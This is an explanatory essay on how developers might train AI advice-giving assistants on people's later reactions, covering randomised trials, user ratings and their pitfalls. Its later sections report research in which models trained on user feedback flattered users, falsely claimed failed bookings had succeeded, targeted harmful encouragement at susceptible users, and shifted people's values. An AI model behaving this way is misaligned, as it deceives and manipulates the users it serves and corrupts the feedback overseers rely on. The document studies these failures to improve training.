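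It may be possible to get some of the benefit of both. Before judging advice to move, an overseer could look at how similar moves had turned out for several thousand other people. The forecast would then rest on real experience, and the assistant would gain nothing by manipulating Ruth's verdict, because it wouldn't affect the assistant's reward. This would work only if those people hadn't been following the same assistant's advice, since otherwise the assistant could influence the records. The records would also have to show the effect of moving, which is hard to learn from people who chose to move.

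## Randomising outcomes to learn which option people value

Suppose a developer surveys thousands of bookkeepers and finds that those who moved from Leeds to Bristol are happier than those who stayed. The move may not be the reason, because the people who moved may have had more savings or better health, and might have been happier than the others even if they had stayed. Nobody can check by asking them, because each person has experienced only one of the two outcomes.

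### Potential outcomes

Statisticians describe this problem by giving each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is how satisfied the person would be after moving, and Y(0) is how satisfied they would be after staying. The effect of moving on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but an observer sees only one of the two numbers. The table shows both for four imaginary colleagues of Ruth's.

| Person | Y(1), in Bristol | Y(0), in Leeds | Effect of moving | What they choose |
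|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 8 | 7 | +1 | Move |
| Beth | 9 | 7 | +2 | Move |
| Carl | 3 | 5 | −2 | Stay |
| Dina | 4 | 5 | −1 | Stay |

The two who move average 8.5 and the two who stay average 5, so a survey would show a gap of 3.5. This gap has two parts:

observed gap = average effect on movers + (movers' average Y(0) − stayers' average Y(0))

Moving raised the movers' satisfaction by 1.5 points on average. The other 2 points of the difference exist because Amir and Beth would have been more satisfied than Carl and Dina even if all four had stayed in Leeds. A reward model trained on the survey would score moving far above staying, and an assistant trained with that reward model might advise Carl to move to Bristol, where he would be 2 points less satisfied.

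Now suppose we take thousands of people like these four and flip a coin for each to decide who moves. The result doesn't depend on anyone's savings or temperament, so those who move and those who stay will be alike on average. Both groups will average 6, which correctly shows that the average effect of moving is zero.

The coin can't show what moving does to each person. Here moving helps two people and harms two, but the averages would also be 6 and 6 if it made no difference to anybody. A developer can compare movers and stayers within a smaller group, such as people with family in Leeds, but the result is still an average for that group.

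A university could assign dormitories at random because it had rooms to allocate, but nobody has the authority to assign jobs or marriages that way. The economist Steven Levitt therefore looked for people willing to make such decisions by coin toss.

### Levitt's coin tosses

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website that Levitt opened in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. He advertised it mainly through his popular economics podcast and blog, Freakonomics. Visitors picked a question such as "Should I quit my job?", rated their happiness, estimated how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least that long. Over about a year, people made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and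 762 about moving.

Two months after the coin toss, about 63 per cent of the people who replied had followed the result, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Getting heads instead of tails therefore raised the chance of making a change by about 26 percentage points. The effect was only 11 points for decisions that independent raters considered important, such as quitting a job or having a child.

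Since most people ignored the coin on important decisions, comparing everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails would greatly understate the effect of a change. Levitt corrected for this by dividing one difference by another:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

On important decisions, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier after six months than those who got tails. The working-paper version of *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) gives the happiness scale as 1 to 10. If the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did, the whole difference must come from the roughly 11 per cent of people it swayed. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives them an average gain of about 2.15 points.

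The table gives the published results at six months. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically be off by chance.

| Decisions | Extra share who changed after heads | How much happier changers were | Estimated effect of changing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 points | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Important | 11 points | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Less important | 30 points | 0.19 | −0.08 | 0.19 |
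| Moving | 9 points | 0.82 | 3.18 | 2.78 |

The third column compares people who changed with people who didn't, regardless of how the coin landed, so it has the same problem as the survey of bookkeepers. The fourth column uses only the differences that the coin toss created. It suggests a large benefit for important decisions, though given the standard error, the benefit could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4 points.

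The results for moving are too imprecise to help Ruth. In the two-month survey, heads raised the share who had moved by only 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number produced an estimated gain of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

### Who tossed and who replied

The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, and many were fans of Freakonomics. As Levitt intended, they were also people who couldn't decide. Divorce may be terrible for most married couples but still a good idea for a couple close to separating. The estimate applies only to undecided people whose choice would change because of a coin toss, so a developer couldn't use it to score advice for someone who is happily settled.

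Attrition is another concern. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, although some people joined too late to receive the second survey. About 30 per cent of participants had named a friend whom Levitt could also survey, which let him check whether people who followed the coin were more likely to reply. On important decisions, 75 per cent of people whose friends said they had followed the coin completed the six-month survey, compared with 68 per cent of those whose friends said they hadn't. Levitt calculates that this difference could account for 25 to 30 per cent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months.

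It would be more damaging if happy people replied more readily after heads than after tails. The friends' answers show no clear sign of that, but each group in this check had only about 100 to 150 people, so the check could easily have missed a small bias. The correction multiplies any such bias by nine, just as it multiplies the 0.24, so a false difference of 0.1 points in the replies would add about 0.9 to the estimated effect.

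The coin may also have affected happiness directly. People feel less regret when they don't feel responsible for a choice, and Levitt suggests that some participants used the coin for that reason. The comparison would still be fair if the coin relieved people equally after heads and tails, but the estimate would be too high if people found it especially comforting to blame the coin for a break-up. So the direction of Levitt's result for important decisions is more believable than its size.

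### Happiness and the right decision

Levitt concludes that people are too cautious about major changes, because people who are undecided should on average do equally well either way. This reasoning holds only if happiness is all they care about. Someone who also values prestige, as the medical students did when they ranked hospitals, could be completely undecided and still be happier with one option.

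However, Levitt also asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision. On a scale where "correct" counts as 1, "wrong" as 0 and anything else as 0.5, making an important change raised the average answer by 0.46. Their answers support his conclusion better than their happiness does, because people can take duty and prestige into account when they judge a decision.

For less important decisions, making a change raised the "correct decision" answer by 0.29 but had no clear effect on happiness. Trying to break a bad habit, for example, left people no happier after two months and possibly a little less happy, but they were more likely to think they had decided correctly. According to their friends, only about one in five of those who tried had succeeded. Across all participants, the correlation between happiness and thinking the decision correct was 0.18. Even when random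 assignment shows what caused each reaction, a developer still has to choose which reaction to train on.

Levitt's participants also show how pairwise comparisons might go wrong. If people like them had compared advice to change with advice to stay, they might have split about evenly, and the Bradley–Terry formula would have given the two answers similar scores. But the participants' later judgments suggest that advice to change should have scored higher.

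### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They reported higher well-being and became less politically polarised, but also knew less about the news.

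After a month away from Facebook, people used it much less and put a lower monetary value on it. This is more useful than a happiness rating alone, because it shows that the month away also changed people's choices. A reward model trained on their original choices would have scored Facebook higher than they would have a month later.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that an assistant should tell everyone to quit. Someone who cares about being well informed might accept slightly lower well-being in return for the news. The potential-outcomes method also usually assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on which option other people get. When the participants left Facebook, most of their friends stayed, so leaving might feel quite different if an assistant persuaded the whole group to quit.

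### Trying both options

Sometimes one person can try both options, at least for a while. In the PISCES trial, as CancerNetwork's *PISCES* describes, Bernard Escudier and colleagues enrolled 169 patients with kidney cancer that had spread. Patients took either pazopanib or sunitinib for ten weeks, had a two-week break, and then took the other drug for ten weeks. The researchers randomised the order so that neither drug would always come later in the illness. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug was which.

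The researchers then asked patients which drug they would prefer to continue with. According to *Cost-effectiveness of pazopanib versus sunitinib for metastatic renal cell carcinoma*, they told patients to assume that both drugs were equally effective, so that the choice would depend on how the treatment had felt. This assumption was reasonable, because *Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors in the Treatment of Metastasised Renal Cell Carcinoma* reports that patients in a separate trial typically survived 28.4 months on pazopanib and 29.3 on sunitinib, a difference that could be due to chance.

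In *Randomized Controlled Double Blind Cross Over Trial Assessing Treatment Preference*, Escudier reports that 70 per cent of patients preferred pazopanib, 22 per cent preferred sunitinib, and 8 per cent had no preference. Patients who chose pazopanib mainly mentioned less fatigue and a better quality of life, while those who chose sunitinib most often mentioned less diarrhoea.

A developer could use these answers in an ordinary reward model, because they are pairwise comparisons. Of the patients with a preference, 76 per cent chose pazopanib, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a score gap of about 1.2. The comparisons come from people who had experienced both options. They also show that some patients preferred one drug and some the other, which two group averages could not have shown.

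The main analysis left out patients whose cancer had progressed before the switch and those who hadn't taken both drugs. They probably included some of the people who had the worst time on the first drug. Escudier reports that more patients also preferred pazopanib in an analysis of everyone randomised. MDedge's *Patients Pick Pazopanib Over Sunitinib for Metastatic RCC* notes that GlaxoSmithKline, which made pazopanib, sponsored the trial. A representative of Pfizer, which made sunitinib, objected in The Hospitalist that the trial hadn't fully captured patients' preferences.

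The timing of the trial may have biased patients against sunitinib. Patients normally take the drug for four weeks and then rest for two, so a ten-week course ends after four weeks on the drug, when side effects tend to be worst, and patients may have judged each course partly by how it ended. The researchers also didn't ask patients for a preference before treatment, so we can't tell from the trial whether experience changed anyone's mind.

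Ruth could do something similar by renting a room in Bristol for a month. She would learn about the commute, but probably not what it is like to live there long enough to make friends.

### Following an assistant's advice

The trials described so far randomised a drug, a month without Facebook, or advice from a coin toss. To train an assistant, a developer would need to randomise what the assistant writes. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that came close to this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Researchers recruited 2,302 people in Britain for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

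Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants returned. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. Even among those who described their problem as very serious, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up there was no clear difference. A developer who trained an assistant on these immediate scores might teach it to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies.

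People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 points more on the same measure than people who didn't. But the researchers hadn't randomised who followed it, and people who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. The hobby group's results make that explanation more plausible, because people who followed the advice there improved by 0.17 points more than those who didn't, even though the advice was about hobbies. A reward model trained on reports from people who took an assistant's advice would credit the advice with this kind of improvement.

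The researchers also randomised eight versions of the assistant's instructions, half of which let it see the person's background and questionnaire answers. Access to this information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, though not above that of the hobby group. This result is the closest to the data needed to train a reward model, because it shows that one way of answering led to better outcomes than another. The trial doesn't show which pieces of advice were good, since nobody randomised whether someone like Ruth heard the case for Bristol or Leeds. It also can't show whether advice is better than no conversation.

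*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied personalisation over a longer period. It randomly assigned 992 people to one of three assistants and had them discuss relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One assistant used summaries of earlier conversations, another used a survey the person had filled in beforehand, and the third had no personal information. People's views of the assistant's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and not with personalisation. However, everyone talked to an assistant, so the study had no randomised comparison for the changes over the five days.

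Akbulut and colleagues also measured "decision regret", by which they meant regret about having told the assistant personal information. A developer couldn't learn from that question whether people regretted ending a relationship, and five days would be too soon to ask.

Even a randomised trial can contain comparisons that aren't random. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. Very heavy use was associated with more emotional dependence and less socialising. But participants largely chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse.

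### How many people it takes

Randomised trials avoid the problem of selection, but they need many people. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference when none exists at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If option A is better than option B by 0.2 standard deviations, a fairly small difference, and everyone accepts the option they are assigned, the trial needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or 392 people per group.

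If the assignment shifts behaviour by only 26 percentage points, as the coin did, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.26 × 0.2, or 0.052. The formula divides by the square of this difference, so the trial needs about 5,800 people per group. With a shift of 11 points, as for Levitt's important decisions, it needs about 32,400. Stricter standards also increase the number of people needed. To detect a difference of 0.3, Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group, while this formula gives 174. Their target was higher because they wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference and allowed for testing many outcomes.

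Comparisons made in advance are far easier to collect, but they depend on people's forecasts. Suppose A is better than B by 0.2, but people underestimate A's advantage by 0.3. They will expect A to be worse than B by 0.1, and their comparisons will favour the wrong option.

| Evidence | Difference it shows | People needed per group | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, everyone complies | +0.2 | 392 | A |
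| Random assignment, 26-point shift | +0.052 | 5,800 | A |
| Random assignment, 11-point shift | +0.022 | 32,400 | A |
| Comparisons, forecast error of −0.3 | −0.1 | No number is enough | B |

More comparisons would make this worse. If individual forecasts have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 46 per cent of people will pick A. With 100 comparisons, a developer would find a majority for A about one time in five, by luck. With 10,000, the developer would almost certainly find a majority for B and be very confident in the wrong answer.

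If people underestimated A's advantage by only 0.1, they would still expect A to be better, and a few thousand comparisons would give the right answer without the expense of a trial. So the trial is worth running only when forecast errors are likely to be larger than the real difference and to favour the worse option.

Reactions to randomly assigned outcomes can also favour the worse option, because random assignment doesn't remove the effect of surprise. Suppose people add half of any surprise to their reaction, as in the earlier example, and expect A to be better by 0.8 when it is actually better by 0.2. The difference in their reactions will be 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8), or −0.1. The reactions would therefore favour B, however many people took part, even though comparisons would favour A. As with other reactions, recording people's expectations in advance would reduce this risk.

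### A reward model trained on randomised outcomes

No developer has published a reward model trained on people's reactions to randomly assigned life advice, but the trials suggest how one might work:

1. The developer finds people who are undecided about something, such as a move, and who agree to take part. They record what they expect from each option.
2. Experts approve several different answers to each person's question, and the assistant gives one at random.
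3. The developer asks everyone for a verdict after the same interval, including people who ignored the answer.
4. The developer fits a reward model r to predict the verdict y from the request x and the answer a, by making the squared error (y − r(x, a))² as small as possible.

Suppose people who got the warm answer about Bristol later rate their lives 6.2 on average, and people who got the drier answer rate theirs 6.5. The reward model would learn to score the drier answer 0.3 higher for similar requests.

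The developer doesn't need Levitt's correction for people who ignored the coin. Levitt wanted to know the effect of quitting a job, but a developer wants to know the effect of giving an answer, including its effect on people who don't follow it, so good advice that nobody takes should get little credit. An answer usually has a much smaller effect than a change like quitting a job, so the trial needs a large sample.

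The same data can help to predict how a new assistant would do before anyone uses it:

estimated value = average of y × (new assistant's chance of giving answer a / trial's chance of giving answer a)

If the trial gave each answer half the time, and the new assistant would give the drier one 90 per cent of the time, each verdict on the drier answer counts 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 times, and each verdict on the warm answer counts 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2 times. The estimate for the new assistant is 0.5 × 1.8 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 6.2, or 6.47. This works only for answers that the trial included, so an assistant that learns to write something quite different would need a new trial.

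Using trials to correct comparisons would be cheaper than using them to replace comparisons. A developer could run one large trial on a question such as whether to change jobs, and have labellers compare the same answers. If the advice to change scored 0.1 lower than the alternative with labellers but 0.2 higher in the trial, the developer could add 0.3 to labellers' scores for that kind of advice in similar cases. This assumes that people make the same error about similar decisions. Levitt's estimates for separate questions are too imprecise to test that assumption.

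### Consent and other people

Levitt's participants went to a website and asked for a coin toss, whereas people who ask an assistant for advice normally assume that it is giving them the best answer it can. A developer who secretly varied the advice would therefore be deceiving them. In medicine, researchers generally randomise patients only when experts don't know which treatment is better, and they stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. A developer could follow both rules. Luettgau and colleagues used a separate model to check each message and replace any that might be harmful before participants saw it.

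These rules exclude a lot of advice. No one should randomise whether an assistant tells someone to leave a violent partner or to stop taking insulin. Ruth's decision to spend her father's last year with him should not be randomised either, since she already knew what mattered to her. The method best suits decisions that the person says are close, so the developer has no randomised evidence for some of the questions where bad advice does the most harm.

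Consent is also harder to obtain when a decision affects other people. The 1,686 tosses about ending a relationship involved partners who had presumably not agreed to let a coin decide. A reward model trained only on the participants' judgements would ignore how the break-up affected their partners.

### Rare and irreversible outcomes

A trial large enough to measure average satisfaction can easily miss a rare disaster. Suppose one answer ruins 1 in 1,000 people financially and another ruins 2 in 1,000. With the same standards as before, a trial would need about 23,500 people per group to detect the difference, even if everyone followed the advice. By the end, the worse answer would have ruined about 23 more people than the better one. With 392 people per group, the whole trial would probably include at most two such cases, which would give the reward model almost no information about which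 answer was riskier.

Developers therefore have to learn about rare harms in other ways, such as accident reports, expert judgement and records of what happened to people who weren't in a trial. These sources bring back the problem of selection, but a developer who ignored them would be treating a lack of evidence about rare harms as evidence of safety.

The method that worked best for the cancer patients can't be used for irreversible outcomes, since nobody can try parenthood for ten weeks and then switch. Such outcomes also often take a long time. Levitt recorded 415 tosses about having a child, but anyone who conceived after the toss would at most have been pregnant at the six-month survey. Even after ten years, random assignment wouldn't solve the problem Harman identified, because many people might be glad of whichever life they got, with or without a child.

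## User reactions collected from deployed AI systems

Developers can learn how people react to a deployed assistant without running a trial. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, say thank you, complain, repeat the question or leave. These reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the person who asked for help rather than a hired labeller. However, most of them are immediate ratings, and OpenAI had problems in 2025 after training on such ratings.

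### OpenAI's update and the appeal of flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and the company withdrew it four days later. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's view that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for example, that a candid answer gets 3 from the main signal and 2 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 1 and 5. The candid answer scores higher, 4 to 3.5, if the thumbs signal counts half as much as the main signal, but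 the flattering answer scores higher, 6 to 5, if the two count equally.

OpenAI had changed other things at the same time, including the model's memory, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because users in a trial rated it positively. If users reward flattery, collecting more of their ratings won't reveal the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

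Myra Cheng and colleagues studied the appeal of flattery in a March 2026 *Science* paper. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, including 2,000 based on online posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models endorsed the user 49 per cent more often than people did. More than 2,400 people then discussed personal disputes with sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. They trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more likely to say they would come back. Sycophantic answers also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective.

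Waiting for a later reaction might not correct this. Suppose Ruth quarrels with her sister about the move, and the assistant assures her that her sister is being selfish. If Ruth never apologises and her sister stops ringing, Ruth may take the silence as proof that the assistant was right. Her sister might disagree, but she isn't asked to rate the advice.

### Half a million rated conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm of this kind in real use. They had language models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, an assistant might confirm that a colleague is plotting against the user, declare a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

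Severe risks were rare. The most common kind, a risk to someone's beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

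| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk to beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last row are partly a result of the method. The classifier often identified those cases by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and a user who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. It identified false beliefs by other signs, such as acting on a supposed conspiracy, and in the December sample most of those users still believed what the assistant had confirmed.

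The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, so the data can't prove that users prefer distorting answers. But if users had noticed the distortion and minded it, they would probably have given lower ratings.

### Harms that people never discover

People can't regret a harm they don't know about. If everyone who discovers a harm regrets it and tells the developer, then:

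share who report regret = share harmed × share of those harmed who find out

Suppose 1,000 people follow each of two kinds of advice.

| Advice | People harmed | Share who find out | People who report regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fridge to buy | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Whether a colleague is plotting against them | 400 | 10% | 40 |

A reward model trained on regret would give the second kind of advice a better score, although it harms four times as many people.

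Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of the December conversations, and signs that they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. They treat these figures as lower bounds, because people may discover a harm much later or never tell the assistant about it. To find the missed cases, a developer needs evidence from someone other than the user. For example, if an assistant told a user that her manager was reading her messages, a reviewer could check whether anything in the conversation supported that.

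A reward model trained on more than users' ratings may do somewhat better. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented conversations that tempt an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and another model labelled the answers that did so. The researchers then had the reward model pick the best answer from larger and larger samples of the 32. The share of its picks that took over the user's judgement barely rose or fell as the samples grew, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

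Some of the answers labelled as taking over look harmless. In one conversation, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten by one o'clock asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model gave 0.84 to an answer that told the user to stop work and eat, and −0.14 to one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. The user might well endorse the first answer a year later.

### Rating the same conversation twice

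Some harms become apparent within days, so a developer could ask users for a second rating then. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE to do this (*Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, 2026). BITE asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, then checks the emails they open for one on the same subject. If someone asks about cheap holidays and later opens a hotel confirmation, BITE shows them the old conversation and asks for a new rating.

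Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them twice, about 44 hours apart on average. They changed their trust rating for an answer 40 times, lowering it 32 times and raising it 8 times. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised an answer's accuracy rating after reading several papers on the subject.

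These results are only suggestive. The researchers tested five qualities, including accuracy and clarity, and only the change in trust passed the usual statistical threshold, with a p-value of 0.045. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result that passed the threshold about 23 per cent of the time. The ratings came from eight people, so one or two sceptics could account for much of the shift.

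About 69 per cent of the conversations concerned homework. Two days may be long enough to find a mistake in an essay plan, but not to see the mark, and certainly not to judge whether moving to Bristol was a good decision. An email on the same subject doesn't show that the person acted on the answer. The researchers didn't measure how the tasks turned out, so they can't tell whether the second ratings were more accurate or reflected hindsight bias. One participant said that the repeated questions had made them warier of the chatbot's praise, so asking for ratings may have changed the ratings.

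### Learning from reactions every night

Users' ordinary replies contain reactions too, and collecting them doesn't interrupt anybody. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested whether a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could keep improving by learning from these reactions. The model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp regularly scored it on 50 held-out tasks. The experiments included 127 completed runs, some lasting a simulated year.

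The table gives average scores out of 100 after 14 days, with simulated customers who reacted plainly to what they got.

| How the judge decided which attempts were successes | Score |
|---|---|
| From the true outcome | 63 |
| From the customer's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| From the model's own assessment | 27 |
| From the model's own assessment after hearing the customer | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

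When the model assessed its own work, its score rose to 55 by day 7 and then fell. In the year-long runs, where the model also received customer feedback, the score ended at about 5, below where it started. One likely reason is that accepting a failure as a success trains the model to repeat it.

Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge and gave it the customer's request and reaction, but not the result. The second version of this judge assessed reactions from more realistic customers, who were often polite about failures. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night because the judge had accepted failed attempts after customers wrote messages such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!" Across the three versions of the judge, seven of 20 runs included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below.

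The third version first decided whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. This cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it misread as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90 per cent of the attempts they trained on were real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why. These runs had only about two accepted attempts a day to learn from, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true outcome.

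Interpreting customers' words more accurately doesn't help when the customers are mistaken. In a customer-service test, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see whether the records had changed. They sincerely thanked the model for work it hadn't done, and 80 per cent of the conversations it trained on were failures. After training, a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4 per cent of the test tasks, down from 23 per cent. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13 per cent, so the mistaken thanks may explain only part of the fall.

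The models were tiny, every customer was simulated, and in the shop the models mostly learned to complete a purchase rather than choose better products. But a developer with a much larger model would face the same limit, because a person's thanks can reflect only what that person knows. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. Politeness rarely stops people from returning a broken product, so a return is probably a more honest reaction than a thank-you.

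### When an assistant influences its own ratings

Training an assistant for higher ratings can teach it to change how people react. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained several language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking system returned an error when the assistant tried to book something for the user. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk users out of making it.

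In another setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. The researchers made 98 per cent of them reward sound advice and 2 per cent reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to use details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, and gave harmful encouragement only to the second group. To see why training leads to this, suppose 98 users in 100 rate sound advice 1 and encouragement −1, while the other two rate sound advice 0 and encouragement 1.

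| What the assistant does | Total rating from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | −96 |
| Encourages only the two who reward it | 100 |

Training favours the third approach, but the average rating rises only from 0.98 to 1, so a developer who watched the average would probably miss the change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either.

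Williams and colleagues found that adding safety examples to the training data helped little. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful often worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims, but the assistant still nudged users not to book. The experiments included no real users, and nobody knows how many people would reward an assistant in these ways. Hired labellers are at least harder to target, because the assistant usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

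An assistant might also change what people value. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, and the system's actions can change that state. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and rates this −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates every showing at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, the total after H rounds of conspiracy theories depends on which Bob does the rating:

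- If Bob's original values count throughout, the total is −100 × H.
- If he rates each round as it happens, the total is −100 + 100 × (H − 1).
- If he rates everything at the end, the total is 100 × H.

| Rounds | Original values | Rated as it happens | Rated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

A system trained on the ratings Bob gives in each round gains from converting him only if it can expect at least three rounds. A system trained on his final verdict gains immediately, because the objections he had before he was converted no longer count. Carroll and colleagues say this gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. A developer who trains only on Ruth's verdict at six months would create the same incentive.

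Using only people's original values causes other problems. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which values should count, and find that each either allows unwelcome influence or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious lets a system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without it, so in Bob's case the system could do nothing. The numbers alone also can't show whether a change is welcome, because the same numbers could describe a child who hated his first violin lesson and came to love playing.

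### Whether later reactions are harder to influence

According to Carroll and colleagues, training on later reactions changes a system's incentives in three ways. Slower kinds of influence become possible, the system has longer to benefit from them, and some drawbacks of influence have time to appear. For example, a misleading headline may win a click today but make the reader trust the site less next month. A system trained only on today's clicks would learn to write such headlines, but training on a year of visits might teach it to avoid them.

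Suppose influencing someone lowers their rating by c in the first round and raises it by g in every later round. Over H rounds, the influence pays when:

g × (H − 1) > c

For Bob, c and g are both 100, so H has to be more than 2. Suppose an assistant could make Ruth easier to please by discouraging her from seeing her friends in Leeds. If this lowered her rating by 6 points in the first month and raised it by half a point in each later month, her total rating would be higher only after 13 months. Training the assistant on the total of six monthly ratings would therefore not reward this behavior, but training it on the total over two years would.

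Whether a later reaction is more trustworthy therefore depends largely on what the person learns in the meantime. A traveller with no booking will find that out at the hotel desk, whatever the assistant claimed, just as the customers in the hindsight experiments found out what their products could do. A user who wrongly believes that a colleague is plotting against them may never get such clear evidence, and may keep discussing the colleague with the same assistant.

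Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a long series of replies could narrow someone's views even if each reply were acceptable on its own, especially if the assistant remembers earlier conversations. They have not observed this, and present it as a risk to investigate. There is little experimental evidence on such gradual influence. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps.

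A developer could look for this kind of influence by varying whether an assistant remembers a conversation. Among people who had asked whether to move, a random half would get an assistant with no record of that conversation. If the people whose assistant remembered it later reported less regret, but were just as likely as the others to move back or run out of money, that would suggest the assistant had changed how they judged the move more than how the move had gone.

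### Missing replies, delay and privacy

Most ordinary users never report back. Nearly everyone in the British trial of AI advice returned for the follow-up, but they had agreed to take part in a study. Suppose 1,000 people follow some advice, and it works out for 800 and goes badly for 200. If 10 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second reply, the developer will hear from 80 satisfied people and 4 unhappy ones. The advice will seem to have failed about 5 per cent of the time, when it failed 20 per cent of the time.

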